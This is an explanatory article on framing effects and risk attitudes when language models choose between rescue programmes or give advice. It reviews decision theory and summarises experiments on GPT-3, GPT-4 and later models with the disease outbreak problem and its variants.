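# Risk attitudes in language model choices about human lives under uncertainty

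## What is a risk attitude when the outcomes are lives?

A chooser's risk attitude is how much of the average outcome they will generally give up to avoid a gamble, or to take one. Economists and psychologists have measured risk attitudes mostly with money, but the concept also applies when the outcomes are people living or dying, as when a health official plans for an epidemic or when a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is asked to recommend one of two rescue plans.

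In the best-known test with lives, Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 percent chose the sure option. Another 155 respondents read the same story with the programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the sure option.

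On the ordinary reading, "200 people will be saved" out of 600 means that 400 will die, so the outcomes are identical, though researchers dispute whether readers take the phrase to mean exactly 200. A framing reversal is a switch between the sure option and the gamble when the same outcomes are described first as gains and then as losses. Tversky and Kahneman saw such reversals among university faculty and physicians too.

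Most replications find the same shift, but smaller. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found an effect slightly larger than the one in an earlier project that pooled 36 samples. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* tabulates the wider survey data behind their study, in which 66 percent chose the sure option under the "saved" wording and 37 percent under the "die" wording. One exception is *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025), which gave 1,000 Americans a Covid-19 version and found a difference of only about 5 percentage points, although most of the 11 other pandemic estimates it collected showed a clear effect.

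Changing the wording can shift people's choices without changing which option most of them prefer. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, used scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wordings, participants chose the gamble 23.8 percent of the time when outcomes were framed as gains and 47.5 percent of the time when they were framed as losses, so the sure option kept its majority in both conditions. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, calls an effect "unidirectional" if choices merely differ between wordings, and "bidirectional" if most people prefer the sure option among gains and the gamble among losses, as in the original result. A language model can likewise show a large framing effect and still favour the sure option under both wordings.

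### Expected value and the price of caution

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible number of lives saved multiplied by its probability. In the outbreak problem, the sure option has an expected value of 1 × 200 = 200, and the gamble has an expected value of 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value and so has no reason to favour either programme. A risk-averse chooser will accept a lower expected value to reduce risk, while a risk-seeking chooser will accept a lower expected value to take more risk. When the expected values are equal, as here, the risk-averse chooser takes the sure 200 and the risk-seeking chooser gambles. "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error," Gaines writes. A chooser violates classical theory only if their risk attitude changes when the same options are described in different words.

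The outbreak problem can expose an inconsistency, but it can't show how many lives a chooser would give up for certainty, because both options save the same number in expectation. We can measure that with the certainty equivalent, which is the sure result that a chooser finds exactly as good as a given gamble.

A gamble with a 50 percent chance of saving 100 people, and nobody otherwise, has an expected value of 50 lives. An experimenter can offer a sure rescue of 10 people instead, then 20, then 30, until the chooser stops preferring the gamble. The number at which this happens is the certainty equivalent. If it is 40, the risk premium, meaning the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, is 10 lives, or 20 percent of expected value. A risk-neutral chooser has a certainty equivalent of 50 and a premium of zero, and a risk-seeking chooser has a negative premium. Stating the premium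 as a percentage lets researchers compare gambles over ten people with gambles over ten thousand.

### Two reasons to play safe

A premium of 10 lives can come from the way a chooser values outcomes or from the way the chooser treats uncertainty. Expected utility theory deals with the valuing. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, writes the expected utility of a gamble g as

EU(g) = Σ p(Eᵢ) × u(oᵢ)

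where p(Eᵢ) is the probability of an event and u(oᵢ) is the utility, or value to the chooser, of the outcome that follows from it. Expected value is the special case in which u rises in step with the number of lives. Suppose instead that u flattens out, so that saving 40 people is worth half as much as saving 100. Then a 50 percent chance of saving 100 is worth exactly as much as a sure 40. This chooser has nothing against risk as such, and simply puts less value on each further life.

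Neth illustrates the other reason with Alice and Bob, who both value two dollars exactly twice as much as one. Each can buy a bet that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for it, and Bob only 10. They agree about the coin and the value of a dollar, and differ only in how much weight they give the worse outcome. A chooser like Bob could count every life equally and still treat a 50 percent chance as if it were 40 percent, which again gives a certainty equivalent of 0.4 × 100 = 40. Standard expected utility cannot represent such a chooser, but risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, can.

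Diminishing value is the natural explanation for caution about money, because a second million buys less of what its owner needs than the first did. This explanation is harder to defend for lives, because the hundredth person loses as much by dying as the first. If someone gives each person equal weight, their utility is linear in the number of lives, and expected utility reduces to expected value. Caution about lives would then need another reason, perhaps a dislike of risk itself or something of value that a head count misses, such as the survival of a community that the gamble might wipe out. A single certainty equivalent of 40 is consistent with all of these explanations.

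### The Allais pattern with lives

Two choices taken together reveal more than one. The economist Maurice Allais first described problems of this type, and they work as well with lives as with money:

| Option | Result | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 people saved for certain | 300 |
| B | 80% chance that 400 are saved, otherwise nobody | 320 |
| C | 25% chance that 300 are saved, otherwise nobody | 75 |
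| D | 20% chance that 400 are saved, otherwise nobody | 80 |

The chooser picks between A and B, and then between C and D. A risk-neutral chooser takes B and D. Anyone who takes A gives up 20 expected lives, about 6 percent of B's expected total, in exchange for certainty. The Allais pattern is to choose A, which is certain, and then D, the riskier option in a pair where neither is certain.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, recall that Kahneman and Tversky found this pattern in 1979 with dollars in place of lives. Most people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and then preferred a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Koch and colleagues give a short proof that no ordinary utility function permits both preferences, and it carries over to lives without change. Set the utility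 of saving nobody to zero. Then:

- A over B requires u(300) > 0.8 × u(400).
- D over C requires 0.2 × u(400) > 0.25 × u(300). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(400) > u(300).

The two lines contradict each other whatever numbers u assigns to 300 and 400 lives. Setting u(0) to zero doesn't affect this, because adding a constant to every outcome's utility raises every option's expected utility by the same amount. Diminishing value can explain a preference for A, but it then also implies a preference for C. So the pattern rules out diminishing value as the whole explanation, which a single cautious choice could not do.

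Choosing both A and D violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, must not change which one the chooser prefers. Suppose one of four tickets is drawn. With three of them the rescue fails whatever anyone decides, and the fourth leads to the choice between A and B. Before the draw, planning to choose A gives a 25 percent chance of saving 300, which is C. Planning to choose B gives a 20 percent chance (0.25 × 0.8) of saving 400, which is D. The three losing tickets are the same under either plan, so they seem to offer no reason to switch. In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) connect the axiom with the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a chooser ignores whatever the alternatives have in common. They explain that the two rules are equivalent when the probabilities are known. Savage's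 own first reaction to Allais's problem violated his principle, and he then revised the reaction to fit it.

There is less direct evidence on how people make risky choices about lives than about money, but Tversky and Kahneman report one case. Most respondents found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80 percent chance of losing 100, even though the gamble has the higher expected toll (80 deaths against 75). When both probabilities were cut to a tenth, most preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. The preference reversed because certainty makes a loss more aversive, and no expected-utility maximiser can hold both preferences.

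Tversky and Kahneman trace such pairs to the certainty effect, in which people give a certain result more weight than its probability warrants. The effect can occur even when the result is certain only under some condition. In another version of the epidemic, lives were at risk only if a particular virus had caused the disease, which had a probability of 10 percent. If it had, one programme meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80 percent chance of losing 100. Overall, this matches the earlier choice between a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives and an 8 percent chance of losing 100, yet respondents answered as if the loss of 75 were truly certain.

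### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory as a description of how people choose. It departs from expected utility theory in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they replace probabilities with decision weights. If a prospect yields x with probability p and y with probability q, and otherwise leaves things as they are, its value is w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y). Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the value function v as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion.

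In the outbreak problem the wording sets the reference point. "Saved" invites a comparison with 600 deaths, so 200 survivors look like a gain. "Die" invites a comparison with no deaths at all, so 400 deaths look like a loss. A square root will do as an illustrative value function, leaving the probabilities as they are:

- Among gains, the sure option is worth √200, about 14.1, and the gamble 1/3 × √600, about 8.2. The sure option wins.
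- Among losses, the sure option hurts by √400 = 20 and the gamble by 2/3 × √600, about 16.3. The gamble wins.

This result comes entirely from the curvature. Loss aversion would multiply the pain of both losses by the same factor, so it wouldn't change which is worse. It starts to matter when a single gamble could bring either gains or losses, such as an emergency treatment that may save patients or kill some who would have recovered without it.

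The decision weights account for the Allais pattern. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little, while certainty keeps its full weight of 1. A chooser takes A over B if the ratio v(300)/v(400) is above w(0.8), and D over C if the same ratio is below w(0.2)/w(0.25). Under expected utility both limits equal 0.8, so no ratio can meet both conditions. With illustrative weights of 0.60 for an 80 percent chance, 0.29 for 25 percent and 0.26 for 20 percent, the limits become 0.60 and about 0.90. A chooser who counts every life equally has a ratio of 0.75, which is between these limits, and so takes A and D.

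Kühberger notes that the later version of the theory, cumulative prospect theory, predicts that the pattern reverses at small probabilities, with risk seeking for unlikely gains and risk aversion for unlikely losses. A chooser who is cautious about a one-in-three chance of saving everyone might therefore take a one-in-a-hundred chance. Tversky and Kahneman described the theory as approximate and incomplete, and said it does not fit every individual. It is also not a guide to how anyone should choose.

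### Known and unknown probabilities

The examples so far state exact probabilities, which is rare in a real emergency. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of ambiguity when they are vague or unknown. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, test both. Some of their scenarios give a 1-in-3 chance of success, and others, about a reserve fund and burning land, give a chance of "10% to 50%". Suppose a gamble had that same 10% to 50% chance of saving 600 people, and the alternative would save 200 for certain. The gamble would save 60 people in expectation at the bottom of the range, 180 at the midpoint and 300 at the top. Someone who refuses it may dislike risk, dislike vagueness, or just suspect that the true chance is near 10%.

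Savage's theory does not allow for a dislike of vagueness. As Pawitan and Lee explain, a person who accepts his axioms must treat every uncertainty as an ordinary probability, whether it concerns a fair coin or an election. Given a range of probabilities, that person would use the single number they would bet on. People often behave differently. In *Prospect theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky inferred from the work of Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who made this problem famous, that vagueness lowers decision weights, so a vague 30 percent counts for less than a clear one. A test that gives probabilities as ranges therefore measures attitudes to risk and ambiguity together, and only exact probabilities isolate the attitude to risk.

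### Reading a choice from a language model

A language model may choose the sure option in one run and the gamble in the next, even with the same prompt, because it samples its reply piece by piece from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. Researchers therefore repeat the question and count the answers. Chandramouli and Gernand put each version of each scenario to six models 30 times per condition, at a temperature of 1.0. They started a new conversation for every run so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They also randomised which option was labelled A and which B, because a model that favoured one letter could otherwise appear cautious or risk-seeking. The model had to reply with a single letter, and if it named both letters or neither, they asked once more.

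In the original outbreak study, 72 percent is a share of people, whereas the same figure for a model is a share of repeated runs of one system on one text, and it may change when the text does. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore say that their error margins mainly reflect variation between runs, not uncertainty about new scenarios. They added paraphrases to test how much the results depended on exact wording. They also added a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite wording, to compare gains with losses within one topic. In this research, a model's risk attitude is a consistent pattern in such answers.

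It also matters whether a model answers directly, as conversational models do, or writes out intermediate steps first, as reasoning models do. Some systems can do either. Chandramouli and Gernand turned off thinking in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash so that all six models would answer directly. A model that writes out steps can use them to calculate both expected values, or to notice that 400 deaths and 200 survivors describe the same event, so a result from one mode may not hold in the other.

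Another drawback of the outbreak problem as a test is that it is famous. Models' training text may include both the problem and the standard analysis, and Chandramouli and Gernand could not check whether any model had been trained on their own scenarios. Recognizing the problem seems to make some difference to how people respond. In the survey that Rachev and colleagues analysed, the 6,946 participants who said they knew the problem showed a smaller framing effect than those who did not.

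## Do models choose differently when lives are described as saved or as lost?

Models that answer directly usually choose differently. Like people, they take the sure option more often when outcomes are described as lives saved, and gamble more often when the same outcomes are described as deaths. It is less clear whether reasoning models do this, because the main study of them asked about money and did not describe the same outcome in both ways.

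### From GPT-3 to the first chatbots

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on versions of the outbreak problem. Jones and Steinhardt put the word "exactly" before "200 people" so that the number could not be read as a minimum. They also used eight population sizes from 60 to 6,000 and eleven probabilities from 1/6 to 5/6. The sure option always saved a fraction of the people equal to the gamble's chance of success, so both options had the same expected value. With the options in either order and under either letter, this made 704 prompts.

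| Chance that the gamble saves everyone | GPT-3 gambles, "saved" wording | GPT-3 gambles, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Below one half | 11.3% | 60.0% |
| Exactly one half | 21.9% | 46.9% |
| Above one half | 84.4% | 93.8% |

When success was unlikely, as in the original problem, GPT-3 usually took the sure option under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "lost" wording. When success was likely, it mostly gambled under both, and the gap shrank to about 9 points. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people might do the same, since a gamble with an 80 percent chance of saving everyone is not very risky. But prospect theory predicts that under the "saved" wording, people would prefer saving 80 percent of the population for certain to an 80 percent chance of saving everyone, because they underweight high probabilities. GPT-3's answers therefore looked human near the original problem's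 probability of one in three, but not across the whole range.

Chandramouli and Gernand report that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz also found a framing effect when they gave GPT-3 classic vignettes from psychology (*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, 2023).

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave three chatbots an almost verbatim copy of the original problem. They tested ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard in March and August 2023, and GPT-4 in August only. Both times, ChatGPT chose the sure option when the options were worded in terms of people who would be "saved" and the gamble when they were worded in terms of people who would "die". One of its explanations contained the plainly false claim that 400 certain deaths are worse than a worst case of 600.

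GPT-4 made the same switch without any such error. It correctly calculated that both programmes would save 200 people on average, or lead to 400 deaths on average under the other wording. It chose the programme with the guarantee when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but the one that might lead to no deaths when they were described as lives lost. The equal averages gave no reason to prefer either programme, and the reason GPT-4 gave for its choice changed with the wording.

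In March, Bard's choice changed with the wording, but in August, after an update, it took the sure option under both wordings. Talboy and Fuller recorded only one answer per test, so the difference between March and August could be due to chance. Even in March, Bard chose the gamble in the "die" version but added that it might choose the sure option if it had to decide immediately.

### Six models, four kinds of loss

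Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment of November 2026 was far larger, with 11,519 choices from six models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each of the four scenarios put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of city equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option saved a third of them, while the gamble saved either all or none. Mirrored versions presented every topic under both wordings. In the outbreak, for example, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain".

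The table shows how often each model chose the sure option when it was given only the scenario. The last column relates to a second part of the experiment, in which models could read up to four cards with more information.

| Model | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
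| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people do, gambling more when outcomes were described as lives lost. The majority choice reversed in four of them, which Kühberger would call a bidirectional effect. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still took the sure option most of the time under loss wording. For comparison, Tversky and Kahneman's respondents shifted by 50 percentage points on the outbreak problem alone.

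These figures combine lives with money, equipment and forest, and Chandramouli and Gernand give separate counts for each scenario only for runs with cards. However, Llama 4 Maverick took the sure option in only 6 of its 120 loss-worded runs. Even if all six were about the outbreak, it gambled in at least 24 of the 30 outbreak runs, where the sure option meant 400 people would die.

Small changes in phrasing also mattered. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios while keeping the numbers and the gain or loss framing the same. The gap between the two framings varied by 7 points across paraphrases in the most consistent model and by 50 points in the least consistent, so a single prompt does not reliably show how strongly framing affects a given model.

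### Letting the models read more

In the second part, a model could ask for up to two, three or four of seven information cards before it chose. Each card gave one line about each option, on cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects or who would be affected. The idea was that knowing more about the options might make a model depend less on how the scenario describes them.

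Every model's gap was smaller with two cards than with none. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole margin of error lay within 10 points of zero. Only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met that standard (GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two). A higher card limit didn't always shrink the gap. Between two cards and four, Qwen3's gap grew from 2 points to 10, and GPT-4o-mini's grew from 36 to 66, more than its gap with no cards.

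Better-informed choices may not explain the whole reduction, because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the risky programme would take effect about two weeks late and had unknown side effects if extended to all 600 people. The models also tended to open the cards on reliability and the worst case, which both restate what could go wrong. A model that gambles under loss wording may switch to the sure option after reading such cards, which would shrink its gap even if it is just as sensitive to wording as before.

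Two other differences make the effect of the cards hard to interpret. The cards used both kinds of wording, since the benefits card listed what each option would save and the worst-case card listed what it would not save. The conversation format also differed, because the model answered in one turn when there were no cards but named the cards it wanted before answering when there were.

### Lives compared with other losses

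The runs with cards do allow a comparison between topics. The gaps below are calculated from Chandramouli and Gernand's combined counts for two, three and four cards, with about 90 runs per wording. With that few runs, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

| Model | People | Money | Equipment | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
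| Qwen3 235B | 16 | −1 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 2 | 19 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49 | 12 | 47 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 79 | 40 | 42 |

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the framing effect nearly disappeared for property but not for people. GPT-4.1 took the sure option in all 90 runs when it was described as saving 200 people, and in 66 of 90 when it was described as 400 deaths, a gap of 27 percentage points. But Gemini's gap was as large for equipment as for people, and GPT-4o-mini's was largest for money. Every model had a gap of at least 15 points for people, while four had gaps close to zero on at least two other topics, so an average over all four topics would hide this difference.

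The gap in people's choices may come partly from the wording. The gain version gives the number saved but doesn't state what happens to the other 400, while the loss version states that 400 people will die. Chandramouli and Gernand accept that readers may not see the two versions as exact complements.

They also gave the original scenarios and the same cards to 198 students at Penn State, who decided for themselves how many cards to open. When students opened one card or none before deciding, they took the sure option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. When they opened two or more, there was no clear difference. However, the students saw the outbreak described only in terms of lives saved, and the loss-worded scenarios, about equipment and forest, always came last. The difference could therefore be due to topic or tiredness as well as wording, and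 the results don't show how these students would have responded to a description in terms of deaths.

The results cover only six models, all from 2024 or 2025, and all six answered without reasoning first. A newer model that reasons first might respond quite differently. The four scenarios also all offer the same choice, between keeping a third for certain and taking a gamble that keeps either all or nothing.

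### Do the models just recognise the problem?

Learning about the outbreak problem in training could distort a model's test results in either direction. The model might repeat the usual human answers, which would make it look more sensitive to wording than it would be in a new emergency. Or it might apply the usual explanation, that both wordings describe the same outcomes, and answer consistently, but still change its answer with the wording of a less familiar problem.

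Most of Jones and Steinhardt's 704 prompts changed the population size or probabilities in the original problem, and GPT-3 still showed a large framing effect whenever success was unlikely. It can't have been matching the exact text, although the prompts kept the familiar story and layout.

Recognition of the "die" version of the outbreak can't explain the whole effect. In Chandramouli and Gernand's original four scenarios, the loss-worded ones are about equipment and forest, so the famous sentence about 400 deaths doesn't appear. Yet without cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points on those four scenarios alone. The mirrored scenarios, which swap the wordings, also produced gaps of at least 23 points.

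Recognition could still explain why GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o kept a gap for people after reading the cards, but any explicit mention of deaths might also have this effect. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. One way to distinguish them would be to use an unfamiliar emergency, such as 450 miners underground and a 40 percent chance of reaching all of them. If the gap remained, the mention of deaths would be the better explanation, and if it disappeared, recognition would be.

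A study could also make the expected values unequal. Suppose the sure option in the outbreak meant 300 deaths instead of 400, with the gamble unchanged. The gamble would then lead to 100 more deaths on average. A model that works through the numbers would have a clear reason to choose the sure option under the "die" wording, but one that just repeats the textbook answer would still gamble.

Even testing a model on a new scenario can't show where a framing effect comes from, because the model may have learned the general pattern from human writing about risky choices without memorizing any particular problem. The source matters little to someone asking for advice, since the answer still depends on the wording.

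### Reasoning models and money

Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models partly because of an earlier result. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models and 360 American participants on the same choices, and concluded that gain and loss framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Their evidence comes from choices about money, and it doesn't show whether models choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently.

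The study used three pairs of prospects, altered slightly from classic ones so that models would be less likely to know them. One pair offered a choice between an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version replaced these gains with losses of the same size. This differs from describing lives as saved or lost, because winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, while "200 of 600 survive" and "400 of 600 die" describe the same one.

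The difference matters because of how Ge and colleagues score consistency. If p(gain) and p(loss) are the shares of answers that pick the gamble in each version, the score for one pair is

1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A chooser gets full marks for making opposite choices in the two versions. Three simple choosers would score as follows on the pair above:

| Chooser | Gains | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
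| Risk-neutral | Gamble (worth 4,000 on average) | Sure loss (3,500 against 4,000) | 1 |
| Cautious in both | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |
| Cautious about gains, bold about losses | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |

The last chooser behaves as prospect theory predicts and as most people do in the outbreak problem, and still gets a perfect score. The consistently cautious chooser gets zero. This may explain why the human participants seemed much less affected by framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. A model that always picked the first option would also score zero, and the order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models.

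The study does provide evidence that reasoning models tend to choose by expected value when money is at stake. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of an ideal chooser who always maximises the expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

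If this also holds for choices about lives, a reasoning model should not be swayed by the wording when one option saves more people on average. In the outbreak problem, both options save the same number on average, so even a risk-neutral model might consistently pick one, choose at random, or choose based on the wording, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

### When a patient asks for advice

People usually ask a chatbot whether to take one course of action, rather than which of two rescue programmes to choose. Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested medical recommendations of this kind in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, published in *NEJM AI*. They gave GPT-4 short clinical cases and had it answer as 500 different clinicians. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75 percent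 of answers when the case gave survival figures, but in only 12 percent when it gave the equivalent mortality figures. This difference of 63 percentage points compares with 34 among physicians in earlier studies. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Wang and Redelmeier tested separately, didn't show the effect in this case.

Describing outcomes as deaths makes models gamble in the outbreak problem, but here it made GPT-4 more cautious. This is probably because the wording draws attention to a different option in each case. "400 people will die" makes the sure option look terrible, and only the gamble offers a chance to avoid those deaths. Mortality figures for an operation make the operation look dangerous, so declining it looks safer. Loss wording seems to push models away from whichever option it makes look worst, so it does not always make them bolder.

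Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, found the same caution across a much wider range of questions. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one, someone with a chronic condition is considering a treatment that has a 60 percent chance of a good result. In the matching version, the treatment has a 40 percent chance of not leading to a good result. They used four probabilities of success, from 20 to 80 percent, and asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

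The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4 percent of matched sets. Outright reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63 percent. Most of the 2,153 changes were smaller steps towards refusal under loss wording:

- In 1,301 sets the advice went from "uncertain" to "no".
- In 681 sets it went from "yes" to "uncertain".

These two groups make up 92 percent of all the changes. A user who describes the chance of failure is therefore more likely to get a less favourable answer, but very unlikely to get the opposite one. Loss wording also made the models rate the action as riskier. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose by about half a point when the chance of success was 20 percent, but by only a tenth of a point when it was 80 percent.

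Random variation accounts for little of the difference between answers to the "saved" and "lost" wordings. In a smaller test with three models and more conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same question disagreed 7 percent of the time, while answers to the two wordings disagreed 34 percent of the time.

This study also complicates the idea that reasoning protects a model from framing effects. GPT-4o-mini changed its advice most often, in 63 percent of sets, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 33 percent, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash (both about 23 percent). Ge and colleagues had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to maximising expected payoff. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' prompts give the chance of success but not how good success or how bad failure would be, so a model can't calculate expected value and must judge in some other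 way. In the smaller conversational test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice only 14 percent of the time.

These percentages combine all four subjects, and even the health questions are mostly not about survival. They show how models advise individuals about important choices, but not how models would weigh a guaranteed number of lives against an uncertain number.

### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy that rewrites the probability in a standard form, stating the chances of both success and failure, before the question reaches the model. "A 60 percent chance of success" and "a 40 percent chance of not succeeding" both become a sentence giving a 60 percent probability of a good result and a 40 percent probability of none. In the test with three models, this cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2 percent to 6.7 percent, about the same as when an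 identical question was repeated.

Much of this agreement is to be expected, because the two prompts are nearly identical once both contain the same sentence. The remedy removes the difference in wording but leaves the model as sensitive to wording as before. It can still be useful in practice, particularly because the more obvious alternative worked less well. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to work out both probabilities themselves and ignore the phrasing, recommendations still changed in 22.8 percent of cases.

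A standard wording may not be neutral, since someone has to decide what it includes and which figure comes first. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, a study of people, found that participants who saw survival figures, either alone or with mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality figures. If models respond similarly, stating both probabilities would make their advice consistent by moving it towards the answer they already give when they see only survival figures. Zhang and colleagues warn that consistent advice can still be bad.

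For rescue choices, the equivalent would be to give both survivors and deaths for every outcome. For example, 200 people live and 400 die under one programme, while under the other either all 600 live or all 600 die. Chandramouli and Gernand's cards came close, because a model that opened the right two would read both what each option saved and what it did not. But the cards added the second description without removing the first, and the gaps for people remained between 16 and 53 points. Replacing the one-sided wording might work better, as it did for advice, but that would need testing in choices about lives.

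## Is a framing reversal always a mistake?

A framing reversal is an error only if a chooser should choose the same option under both wordings. Decision theorists call this requirement description invariance. Kühberger quotes Tversky and Kahneman's formulation, that the preference between options "should be independent of their description".

The argument that a framing reversal is always a mistake starts from the claim that reasons to prefer one rescue programme are facts about what it would do, such as how many people would live and how likely that is. If two texts describe the same programmes, these facts don't change, so whatever favours the sure option under one wording favours it equally under the other. A chooser can still be cautious, bold or neutral about risk, or even violate the independence axiom, as long as the preference doesn't change with the wording.

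When a chooser violates description invariance, whoever words the question can influence who is rescued. An official could describe the outcomes as lives saved to encourage the sure option, or as deaths to encourage the gamble. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, this kind of rewording reversed the majority choice in four of six models.

Reversals can also cost lives. Suppose there are two separate emergencies, each with 600 people at risk, and the numbers differ slightly from the original problem:

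| Emergency | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First, "saved" wording | 190 people are saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, otherwise nobody |
| Second, "die" wording | 390 people die, so 210 live | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise 600 die |

Someone who takes the sure option in the first problem and the gamble in the second saves 190 people, plus a one-third chance of saving 600 more. The opposite choices would save 210 people, plus the same chance of saving 600 more. No attitude to risk can justify the reversal, because the opposite choices save 20 more people at the same risk.

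### Does "200 will be saved" mean exactly 200?

This argument assumes the two wordings describe the same outcomes. The psychologist David Mandel disputed this for the original problem in 2014. In ordinary speech, a number often sets a minimum. For example, someone with 25 dollars can truthfully say they have the 20 dollars they need for a taxi. Mandel proposed that many people read the sure option as "at least 200 people will be saved" in one version and "at least 400 people will die" in the other.

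If the number in the sure option is read as a minimum, that option is better under the "saved" wording, where it saves between 200 and 600 people, than under the "die" wording, where it saves between 0 and 200. The gamble saves 200 on average under both wordings, because its description covers every outcome. A reader who expects the true figure to exceed the stated minimum by 40 would expect the sure option to save 240 people under the "saved" wording and 160 under the "die" wording. Even a risk-neutral reader would then choose the sure option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

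Mandel tested the idea in three experiments, which the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2020) reviews in *Rationalising Framing Effects*. In the first, participants answered both versions. One group read "exactly" before the number in the sure option, and the other read "at least". In the second, each participant read one version of a story about 600 people stranded in a war-torn region, with "exactly", "at least" or neither. In both experiments, the framing effect was large with "at least" and not statistically significant with "exactly".

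The third experiment described the sure option in full, stating that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. This eliminated the framing effect. Mandel also asked participants how they had interpreted the number, and found a framing effect only among those who had read it as a minimum.

Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, doubted that the word made so much difference. They reported these figures from Mandel's second experiment:

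| Sure option | Chose it, "saved" wording | Chose it, "die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| With "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |

The gap halved, but with only about 38 people in each condition, the reduction could easily have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also used "exactly" in his classes, where 63 percent of students chose the certain option when it was described as 200 people saved and 25 percent chose it when it was described as 400 deaths.

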